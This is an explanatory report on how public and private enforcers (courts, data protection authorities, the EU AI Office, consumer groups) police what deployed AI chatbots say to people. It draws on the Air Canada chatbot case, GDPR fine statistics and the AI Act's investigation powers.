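# Who enforces behavioural standards on deployed AI systems

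## What does it take to enforce a rule on how an AI system behaves?

A behavioural standard for AI is a binding rule on what an AI system may say or do to people. Such rules forbid, for example, deceiving customers, manipulating users into harmful decisions and spreading falsehoods about identifiable individuals. They differ from the rules on documentation and training data that make up much of AI regulation, because a breach shows only in how the system behaves once people are using it. Legislators wrote some of these standards specifically for AI, while others come from older consumer and data protection law that applies to any business. Enforcement is public when a regulator, an attorney general or another state body acts, and private when anyone else does, such as a consumer association, a competitor, a campaign group or an injured person.

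### One false answer and what followed

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) largely upheld Moffatt's claim at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. This small case includes everything that enforcement needs.

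To enforce a rule, someone first has to notice that the system broke it. Moffatt learned of the error only when the airline's employees explained that late applications were not possible, and the proof was a screenshot of the chat. Any inspector, rival or journalist can read a false statement in a brochure, but a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and a system built on a language model may word it differently, or get it right, for the next person who asks.

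Some company then has to answer for what the system said. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot is just part of the website, and that the airline is responsible for all of the website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but this did not help Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

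Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved in one chatbot. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything beyond personal purposes. An airline with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and it may also be a provider if it commissioned the chatbot and runs it under its own brand. The chatbot may in turn run on a third company's general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The tribunal did not need to decide which company held which role, and Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot. But a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands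 of deployers' chatbots, and a ruling against one deployer does not fix the others.

Someone with authority also has to order a change. A court can do this with an injunction, which orders a party to stop doing something and is backed by a penalty for each breach. The tribunal's statute lets it order a party to do or stop doing something in some cases, but Moffatt had claimed a refund, and the tribunal ordered only money. The total was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

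Finally, someone has to check that the change holds. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and had written that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The ruling contains no finding on whether it did so, and nobody had the task of finding out. When an Ars Technica reporter visited the website after the decision, it appeared to have no chatbot support, and the airline did not answer a question about this. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed. Moffatt had a remedy, but it was up to the airline whether later grieving customers would get correct answers.

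### Four kinds of enforcer

Enforcers differ in what they are allowed to do and what they are able to do. Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, separates legal powers from capacities such as expertise, money and legitimacy, and argues that influence over regulation depends on both. For example, a regulator may have the right to demand internal documents but lack engineers who can understand them. A campaign group that has such engineers may have no right to demand the documents. Motive matters at least as much as powers and capacities, because most of these enforcers can choose not to act.

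Public regulators act because a statute gives them a mandate, and their budget limits how much they can do. They include national data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies, the attorneys general of US states and the bodies that supervise compliance with the AI Act, which provides its own powers of investigation. Their staff earn nothing extra from a successful case. Because they have more complaints than investigators, they have to choose between cases, and they seldom give priority to a refund of a few hundred dollars.

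Consumer associations act for their members or for consumers at large. One customer's small loss is rarely worth a lawsuit, but the same loss across 50,000 customers may be. Representative actions address this by letting an organisation that the law recognises as a qualified entity sue to stop a practice or win redress for many consumers together. In Germany, a court in Hamm has already ruled in a case over a chatbot.

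A competitor sues to protect its sales. If a rival's chatbot wins customers with false claims, the competitor has a reason to watch closely and act fast, and it knows the market well enough to recognise the claims as false. It has much less reason to care about a chatbot that manipulates lonely users without taking its customers, and it may hesitate to challenge a practice that its own system also uses.

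Campaign groups and injured people both usually depend on a private right of action, a provision in a law that lets private parties sue over breaches of it. Their aims can differ. A campaign group often wants a precedent and picks its case to get one, whereas an injured person may reasonably prefer a good settlement, which ends the case without a ruling that others could use.

### The rules they have to work with

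No single code of conduct for AI systems exists. The main rules that bear on behaviour are these:

- Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, including manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator.
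- Article 50 of the AI Act contains transparency duties. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* confirm. Systems already on the market before that date get extra time only for the machine-readable marking of synthetic content.
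- The accuracy principle of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong.
- The EU's ban on misleading commercial practices covers false information likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase, or a similar decision, that they would not otherwise have made.
- Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it; private people cannot sue under it.
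- US state chatbot laws set duties for particular products. California's law on companion chatbots requires disclosure that the companion is an AI where a reasonable person could be misled, along with a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it gives injured users a private right of action. New York's law on AI companions leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

Had Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer in the EU in late 2026, most of the rules on the list would not have helped. The accuracy principle covers data about people, not refund policies. Article 50 would matter only if the customer had taken the chatbot for a human. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban on manipulation requires all of three things: a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, a material distortion of behaviour, and actual or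 likely significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban can apply even where nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so the airline's lack of intent would not rule it out. But an ordinary wrong answer that costs a traveller C$650 would probably not meet the conditions on technique and harm. That leaves the law on misleading commercial practices, which predates chatbots by many years.

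The newest bans also show how legislators can divide responsibility in advance. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce the forbidden material, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material. An enforcer who acts against the provider of a general image generator therefore has to argue about the quality of its safeguards, which requires technical evidence that a screenshot like Moffatt's could not supply.

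### When a company's own promises become enforceable

AI companies publish usage policies, safety reports and long specifications of the model's character that describe how their models should behave. No statute requires most of this behaviour, but the law on deception can indirectly make it binding.

Suppose a provider advertises that its assistant never recommends products for payment, but the assistant regularly does. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances, and likely to affect their choices. The unlawful act is the company's false claim, so the enforcer needs to prove what the company promised and what the system did, but not that the system's behaviour is itself illegal. Similarly, under EU law, a trader that publicly says it is bound by a code of conduct and then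 breaks a firm and verifiable commitment in it may be engaging in a misleading practice if this is likely to affect the average consumer's choices.

Deception law holds companies to their word but does not set a minimum standard for how their AI systems behave. This gives companies a perverse incentive to promise less, since doing so lowers their risk. A company that gets caught can often comply by deleting the claim instead of repairing the model. Some claims are also difficult to challenge. "We aim to make our model honest" is hard to disprove, and a technical document that few customers read may not have influenced anybody's purchase.

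### What makes a penalty deter

The basic economic model of deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and sanctioned × size of the sanction

A company that weighs only costs and benefits will comply when the expected penalty exceeds what it gains by breaking the rule. For chatbots, the problem is that a sanction is unlikely. If one in ten misled customers notices the error, one in ten of those brings a claim, and half of the claims succeed, the chance of a sanction is 1 in 200. With a sanction the size of Moffatt's award, the expected penalty is about C$4 for each misled customer. But when a customer pays the full fare and doesn't pursue a claim, the airline keeps about C$650 more than if it had honoured the chatbot's answer. For the sanction alone to offset that gain, each successful claim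 would have to cost the airline about C$130,000.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why legislators favour large fines and why compensation for individual losses is a weak deterrent when few people claim it. An injunction affects both factors. It sets a penalty for the next breach in advance, and the claimant who obtained it knows exactly what to look for.

With AI, the expected penalty can only influence how much a company spends on testing, monitoring and correcting a system. No one at Air Canada decided to mislead Moffatt, for example. If a company cannot tell how much care the law demands, the threat of a heavy penalty may push it to drop a useful and lawful product.

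### Public or private enforcement

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about who should enforce rules. The first argument for private parties is that the victim and the rival usually know of a breach before any official does. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, a German study of the EU's digital laws, adds that private enforcement brings in private money and produces more court decisions, which make the law clearer for everyone. An authority, however, can often compel a company to hand over internal records, which may reveal that 10,000 customers received the same wrong answer and that the company knew.

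Under the AI Act, though, much public enforcement consists of supervising companies' own compliance efforts. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) describes authorities that survey and monitor the compliance systems companies have set up, and that need their own discovery mechanisms before they can open investigations on their own initiative. Such an authority may learn a lot about a provider's procedures but little about what its chatbot has recently told people.

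Private enforcement can produce too few suits or too many. A private claimant compares the likely award with the cost of suing and has no reason to count the benefit to other people, so harm that consists of many small losses attracts too few suits. Moffatt went ahead without a lawyer, in a tribunal designed to be cheap, where the fees were C$125. Large awards have the opposite effect. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that a high fine, set to make up for a low chance of detection, would attract profit-seeking private enforcers, who would raise the chance of detection and so deter too much. A public authority can decline a case whose costs to society exceed its benefits, but it can also decline one because it is short of staff or reluctant to confront a powerful company, and outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart.

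Having several enforcers at once can lead to duplicate cases. A regulator, an association, a competitor and a customer could all take action against the same deployer over one false answer, with four sets of lawyers and possibly conflicting orders. It can also lead to abusive suits, since a weak claim can still be profitable if the defendant finds it cheaper to settle than to fight. Sierek thinks the danger of over-enforcement is greatest where companies cannot reliably tell lawful from unlawful conduct, and sees the EU's digital laws as chronically uncertain in this way. The worry is fair, but court decisions help to clarify the law, so the uncertainty lasts longer if nobody sues.

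EU case law requires member states to allow private claims for some breaches, but not all. In two decisions that Sierek discusses, *Genil 48* and *TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice left the matter to national law, provided that enforcement remains effective. But in *Courage*, on competition law, and *Muñoz*, on the labelling of fruit, it held that private parties must be able to sue, partly because authorities struggle to detect such breaches alone. Sierek cautiously concludes from these rulings that member states must allow private claims where public supervision detects too few breaches. This is likely when a law creates duties between private parties, since the authority takes no part in their dealings. A chatbot's conversation with a customer closely matches this situation.

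## What does the GDPR's record show about data protection authorities?

Data protection authorities have more experience with large technology companies than any other European public bodies that could police what AI systems say to people. They have enforced the GDPR since May 2018, and several have already acted against chatbots. Behavioural standards are only a small part of their work. A false statement about a person can breach the accuracy principle, but most cases concern matters such as security, consent, advertising or surveillance cameras. The record is still useful because it shows how regulators with strong legal powers fare against companies that can afford to resist.

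### How a complaint travels

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a teacher in Graz was convicted of fraud. Article 77 of the GDPR lets the teacher complain to the data protection authority in the country where they live or work, or where the breach occurred. The complaint is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and inform the teacher of its progress and the outcome.

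If the chatbot's provider has its European headquarters in Dublin, the Austrian authority will usually have to pass the case to the Irish one. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rules, the authority in the company's home state takes the lead on processing that affects people in several countries. This lead authority can demand documents, carry out audits and enter premises. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a relevant and reasoned objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit, and the Board settles the dispute by a binding vote.

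The dispute procedure can change the result considerably. In an Irish inquiry into how WhatsApp informed its users, other national authorities objected to the draft decision. The Board then required a much higher fine than the Irish authority had planned, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The final fine, set in August 2021, was €225 million.

Once an authority finds a breach, Article 58 lets it issue a warning or a reprimand, order the company to change its practices, order it to correct or erase data, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It can also impose a fine, alone or on top of another measure. Article 83 caps fines for the most serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and requires authorities to weigh factors such as gravity, duration and intent. Fines go to the state, so a person whose data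 is wrong would probably care most about getting it corrected.

Enforcement can take a very long time. Consumer groups complained about Google's use of location data in 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). In 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into the company's conduct between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). In September 2026, the DPC fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to bring its processing into compliance (Stanciuc, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*, 2026). Google had already changed some of its practices by then. It challenged the fine in court that November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

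### Fines imposed and fines paid

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total fines from May 2018 to January 2026 at €7.1 billion across the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK. Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion of this because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. France follows with €1.1 billion, some of it under other privacy rules, and Luxembourg with €747 million, nearly all from a single fine on Amazon.

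Another law firm, CMS, keeps a public database of individual fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with complete details by 1 March 2026, totalling €6.11 billion. CMS no longer ranks the Amazon fine, which a court has since annulled, among the ten largest, and this probably explains most of the gap between the two firms' totals. Both firms can count only public fines, and CMS believes the true number of cases is significantly higher. Its average fine of €2.28 million is a poor guide to a typical case because a few enormous fines pull it up.

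Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected far less in fines than it has imposed. Its *Fines* table, last updated in April 2026, shows about €20 million collected out of €4.04 billion, or 0.5%. Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the court has decided. By April, the DPC had imposed twelve fines of more than €1 million. It had collected one, €17 million from Meta, and the other eleven were under appeal. By September, the total imposed had risen to about €4.5 billion, but barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

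The DPC told The Irish Times that it considered none of the fines uncollectable and that many depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026).

Italy's authority, the Garante, imposes far smaller fines than Ireland's DPC, but it collected more than €37 million in 2025 alone, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). That is nearly twice what the DPC has collected since its first fine in 2020. Irish procedure explains part of the difference, but the size of the fines matters too. A company that owes €50,000 may well find it cheaper to pay than to appeal, whereas one that owes €500 million has a strong incentive to spend a few million on lawyers, and it keeps the use of the money while it appeals.

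Such appeals sometimes succeed. On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the €746 million fine that the country's authority, the CNPD, had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over its behavioural advertising. The judges found that the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and had not considered other sanctions (Foo, 2026, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, Reuters). The CNPD must now carry out that analysis and decide again.

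Amazon's fine and the eleven large Irish fines under appeal total about €4.8 billion. So by spring 2026, courts had annulled or were still reviewing roughly two thirds of the €7.1 billion in fines. PPC Land reports a share of nearly 40%, but this must leave out much of the value of the Irish fines under appeal.

### How large would a fine have to be?

Most cases don't end in a fine. The Austrian campaign group noyb, which brings privacy complaints and lawsuits across Europe, analysed the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023 in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). Its figure covers both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The share of cases that end in a fine varies greatly between countries.

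If 1.3% of cases end in a fine, the expected penalty in the basic deterrence formula is 0.013 times the fine, and the fine must exceed the gain from the breach by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.013, or about 77, before the expected penalty outweighs that gain. The same sum for individual countries gives the following multiples:

| Authority | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
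|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 15 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 24 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 38 |
| Average | 1.3% | 77 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 385 |
| France | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 3,333 |

If a provider saves €1 million by not building a working procedure for correcting false statements about people, a fine would have to be about €77 million to cancel out the saving at the average rate of 1.3%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or €400 million, and 1.3% of that is €5.2 million. On this simple calculation, even the highest possible fine could not deter such a company from a breach worth €6 million.

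These multiples are rough and could be far too high or far too low. Some cases involve conduct that turns out to be lawful, or breaches too small to deserve a fine. If only one case in five involved a serious breach, and all the fines fell on those, the chance of a fine for a serious breach would rise to 6.5% and the multiple would fall to 15. The chance is presumably also higher for a famous company than for a dentist's practice, since nine of the ten largest fines in DLA Piper's survey were against big technology companies. The count also stops at the end of 2023, so it treats cases that were still open, such as Google's then three-year-old location case, as cases without a fine.

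Undetected breaches raise the multiple. If one breach in ten became a case, the average multiple would be 770. The share may be even lower for false chatbot answers, because the person an answer is about often isn't the person who reads it. Delay also weakens a fine. At an interest rate of 5%, €100 million due in eight years is worth about €68 million today. Some fines never become due.

The formula also leaves out every cost other than the fine. An order to stop an advertising practice may cost a company more than the maximum fine would. Companies settle many complaints by giving complainants what they asked for. Bad publicity can drive customers away, and an open investigation can delay a product launch. Nobody has reliably estimated these costs, and for some companies they may well be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

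Fines also seem to affect companies that don't receive them. When noyb surveyed data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would influence its decision makers to comply better, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. These figures measure opinions rather than company behaviour, and they come from people whose position in a company grows stronger when regulators are feared. But if the second figure is even roughly right, one well-publicised fine can improve compliance at many companies.

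### What the authorities say in reply

Several authorities would reject fines as a poor measure of their work. Compliance Week's *'Measured approach' or light-handed GPDR* reports that countries such as Spain, Italy and France have a reputation as keen enforcers, while others, including the Netherlands and Estonia, prefer to guide companies towards compliance and keep fines for demonstrable harm or egregious breaches.

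The Amazon case supports this view. CNPD (2026) notes that the court confirmed nearly all of its analysis of the breaches, and that Amazon had already complied with the order to change its advertising practices before the hearing. A count of fines alone would record the case as a total defeat for the regulator, but the change in practice was probably worth more to Amazon's customers than a payment to the Luxembourg treasury. Still, the change took several years, and the prospect of losing €746 million may have helped bring it about.

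The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also tries to change products before they reach the market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the regulator planned AI products and the regulator recommends changes. If this works, it prevents harm instead of punishing it afterwards with a fine. But it is very hard for outsiders to check whether it works, because the conversations are confidential and statistics don't record harms that never happened. Companies can also ignore the recommendations, and competitors learn little from them.

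Authorities also have heavy caseloads. Ireland's DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). A table in the same report shows four fines for that year, about one for every 2,900 concluded cases. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. PPC Land links this to a paper-based procedure in which defendants must submit physical originals and duplicates.

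noyb does not accept lack of money as an excuse. It notes that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. It also compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there in the same year. This second comparison is weak. A speed camera produces the proof by itself, while a privacy case may require an investigator to work out how a company's systems handle data. The budget figures are harder to explain away, although the Dutch authority did later impose a fine of €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States, which falls outside the period that noyb examined.

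noyb is itself a litigant, and this matters when reading its statistics. It attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023 to its own cases. In 2025 it filed 21 new GDPR complaints and started its first project to win collective redress for users, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*. A group that lives by bringing cases has an interest in showing that authorities do too little without it. The underlying numbers come from the authorities, however, and noyb's share of the fines supports a point that does not depend on its motives. A small organisation with a few good lawyers set off a large part of the biggest public cases, so the boundary between public and private enforcement is less clear in practice than in theory.

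### Italy's orders against chatbots

The Garante has intervened against AI systems more often than any other European authority. Its first target was Replika, a companion chatbot from the US company Luka. On 2 February 2023 the Garante urgently ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, mainly because of the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka had no working age check at the time. Luka later added one, but when the Garante fined the company €5 million in April 2025, it found that the check still had flaws.

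The ChatGPT case began with news reports of a bug that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that the Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do for the ban to end.

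OpenAI responded within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, giving users a way to keep their data out of training and introducing an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It made these changes to a product with a huge number of users long before any fine.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the data breach, had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had launched ChatGPT without checking users' ages. None of the violations in the decision was a false statement by the chatbot. In April 2024, noyb had complained to the Austrian authority about such statements.

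On 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled on appeal the entire decision against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally started sanction proceedings, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the DPC, because competence can move to a new lead authority until a final decision is made.

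The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court saw no legal basis for this distinction. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is continuing or complete, and a court would have to examine the merits before deciding which authority was competent. The date of the final decision is much easier to establish.

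In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga warn of an enforcement gap when an AI product is launched. As PPC Land summarises their argument, the court took the case away from Italy without deciding that Ireland may judge what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment, so possibly no authority can. Other foreign companies could copy this sequence by launching without a European office, waiting for the first investigations and then setting up in the country whose regulator they prefer.

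The court's rule is clear and easy to apply, but the critics are more persuasive about its effects. A company should not be able to stop a nearly finished investigation by opening an office elsewhere. A single judge made the ruling at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. When the Cross-Border Data Forum reviewed the matter in March, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

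The Garante used urgent orders again in later cases. In January 2025 it barred the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek from processing the data of users in Italy, within days of the service's first millions of downloads. More than a year later, the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force and the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. There is no sign that DeepSeek redesigned the product for Italian users. The Garante also issued a provisional order against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

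In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented characters, only €158,000. The reasons included an inadequate privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. At a 1.3% chance of a fine this size, the expected fine would be about €2,000, which would offset a gain of the same amount.

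Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has got AI companies to change their practices without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and within about a month X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned training data, although Meta's output filters also affect what its models produce. A formal inquiry into X and Grok followed in February 2026, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

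Companies that changed their products quickly did so after an authority threatened to block something they wanted soon, such as access to a national market or permission to train a new model. Fines came years later, and the largest one against a chatbot company was overturned on its first appeal. Most of the changes were to notices, age checks and options to object. Age checks affect how a chatbot treats people by limiting who can use it, but none of these interventions has been shown to make a chatbot more truthful.

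### Companies that ignore the order

Blocking a service is a strong threat only if the company wants to do business in the country. Clearview AI, a US company, collects photos of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it, and left the fines unpaid. In 2023 the French authority fined it a further €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had obeyed the order to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it held. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

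Years of fines produced no visible change in Clearview's product. Clearview told the authorities that it had no customers in the EU, and a European fine doesn't make its database less useful to an American police force. OpenAI, by contrast, had a large European market to lose and wanted to return to Italy. The company behind Clothoff may be in a position similar to Clearview's. An authority can still try to act against the payment providers, app stores or hosting companies that such a business depends on, but it would have to bring separate cases against them.

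### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU passed Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 to speed up cross-border cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, but will apply only to cross-border complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027, as the law firm Matheson explains.

Under the regulation, authorities will have 12 months for simple cases and 15 months for more complex ones, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. They can extend the longer deadline by up to 12 months in the most difficult cases. The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry into Google's location data took more than six years, so a 27-month limit would be a great improvement if authorities meet it. To do so, they will need enough staff, which the regulation does not provide. The deadlines also don't apply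 to the courts, where most of the money from Irish fines is held up.

The regulation also allows an authority to close a complaint early if the alleged breach has stopped, although the complainant can object. This will close many disputes about unanswered letters and unwanted emails, and it should leave more time for serious cases. It is less suitable for chatbots. If the provider in the Graz example blocks all answers about the teacher, the authority may consider the matter resolved, while the same model continues to produce false claims of convictions about other people who have not yet found out.

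## What can the EU AI Act's authorities find out and order?

The EU AI Act creates a second group of public enforcers alongside the data protection authorities. Legislators designed the new group's powers for AI, so its members can, for example, demand access to a model and test it instead of relying on a user's screenshot. But they have held the most important powers only since 2 August 2026, and by early December the best-known of them, the AI Office, had used its powers mainly to ask questions.

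### Who supervises which AI

The Act splits supervision between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models. Market surveillance authorities in each member state check most AI systems, as similar authorities already do for toys and machines. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid of central and national enforcement and cites researchers who say the national part dominates.

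The difference between a model and a system matters for behavioural standards because the Act sets different rules for each. A model is the trained software that produces the answers. A system is the product people use, with its interface, instructions and filters. The rules for models cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risks such as threats to public security or democratic processes. The ban on manipulation and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI apply to systems. If the AI Office supervised only models, it would have little power over what chatbots tell people.

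The original Article 75, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, let the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), widened that role. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office's competence over these systems is now exclusive. It also has exclusive competence over systems whose underlying model was developed by another company in the provider's group, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

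For chatbots, the division now works like this:

| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A company offers a chatbot built on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A very large platform builds an assistant into its service | AI Office |
| A software firm sells a booking chatbot built on another company's model | National authority |
| A hotel uses that booking chatbot on its website | National authority |
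| A clinic uses a chatbot whose provider also made the model | AI Office for the provider, national authority for the clinic |

National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, regulated products, courts and the police, even if one company made both the model and the system. But the European Commission now supervises the best-known chatbots. National authorities would normally supervise an airline chatbot like Air Canada's, unless the airline had developed its own general-purpose model.

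### What the AI Office can demand from a model provider

The AI Office usually starts by requesting information. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a model provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the possible fines. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a formal "structured dialogue" with the company.

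A request mostly yields what the company knows and writes down. False answers are punishable, but the AI Office has to find out that they are false. Several research and campaign organisations argue in an open letter that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

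Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. An evaluator could collect evidence that no individual user could, for example by asking the model the same medical question in 5,000 different wordings and counting the dangerous answers.

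The two grounds for an evaluation limit its use. A model that often invents refund policies doesn't in itself breach the rules for models, and it is hardly a systemic risk. Harmful manipulation fits the systemic-risk ground better, because the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they comply, includes it among the systemic risks that signatories must assess.

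Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. An order to comply or reduce a risk could improve every chatbot that runs on the model, unlike the ruling against Air Canada. Withdrawal would be much harsher, since it could also disable thousands of products that had caused no harm.

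Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider risks a fine for breaching its obligations intentionally or negligently, or for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or disregarding a measure. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR.

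Outside experts can push the AI Office to look at a model. Article 90 lets the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or should be classed as having systemic risk. An alert permits the Commission to use its powers but doesn't oblige it to. A university team that discovers a pattern of manipulation can try to convince the panel to send an alert, which the Commission would find harder to ignore than an email from the team itself.

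### What it can do about a chatbot

The amending regulation also gives the AI Office detailed powers over the systems it supervises. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to give them access to an AI system, explain it, and keep data that may be needed as evidence. The power to have data kept could be very useful with chatbots, because a company may otherwise delete old conversations before anyone has examined them.

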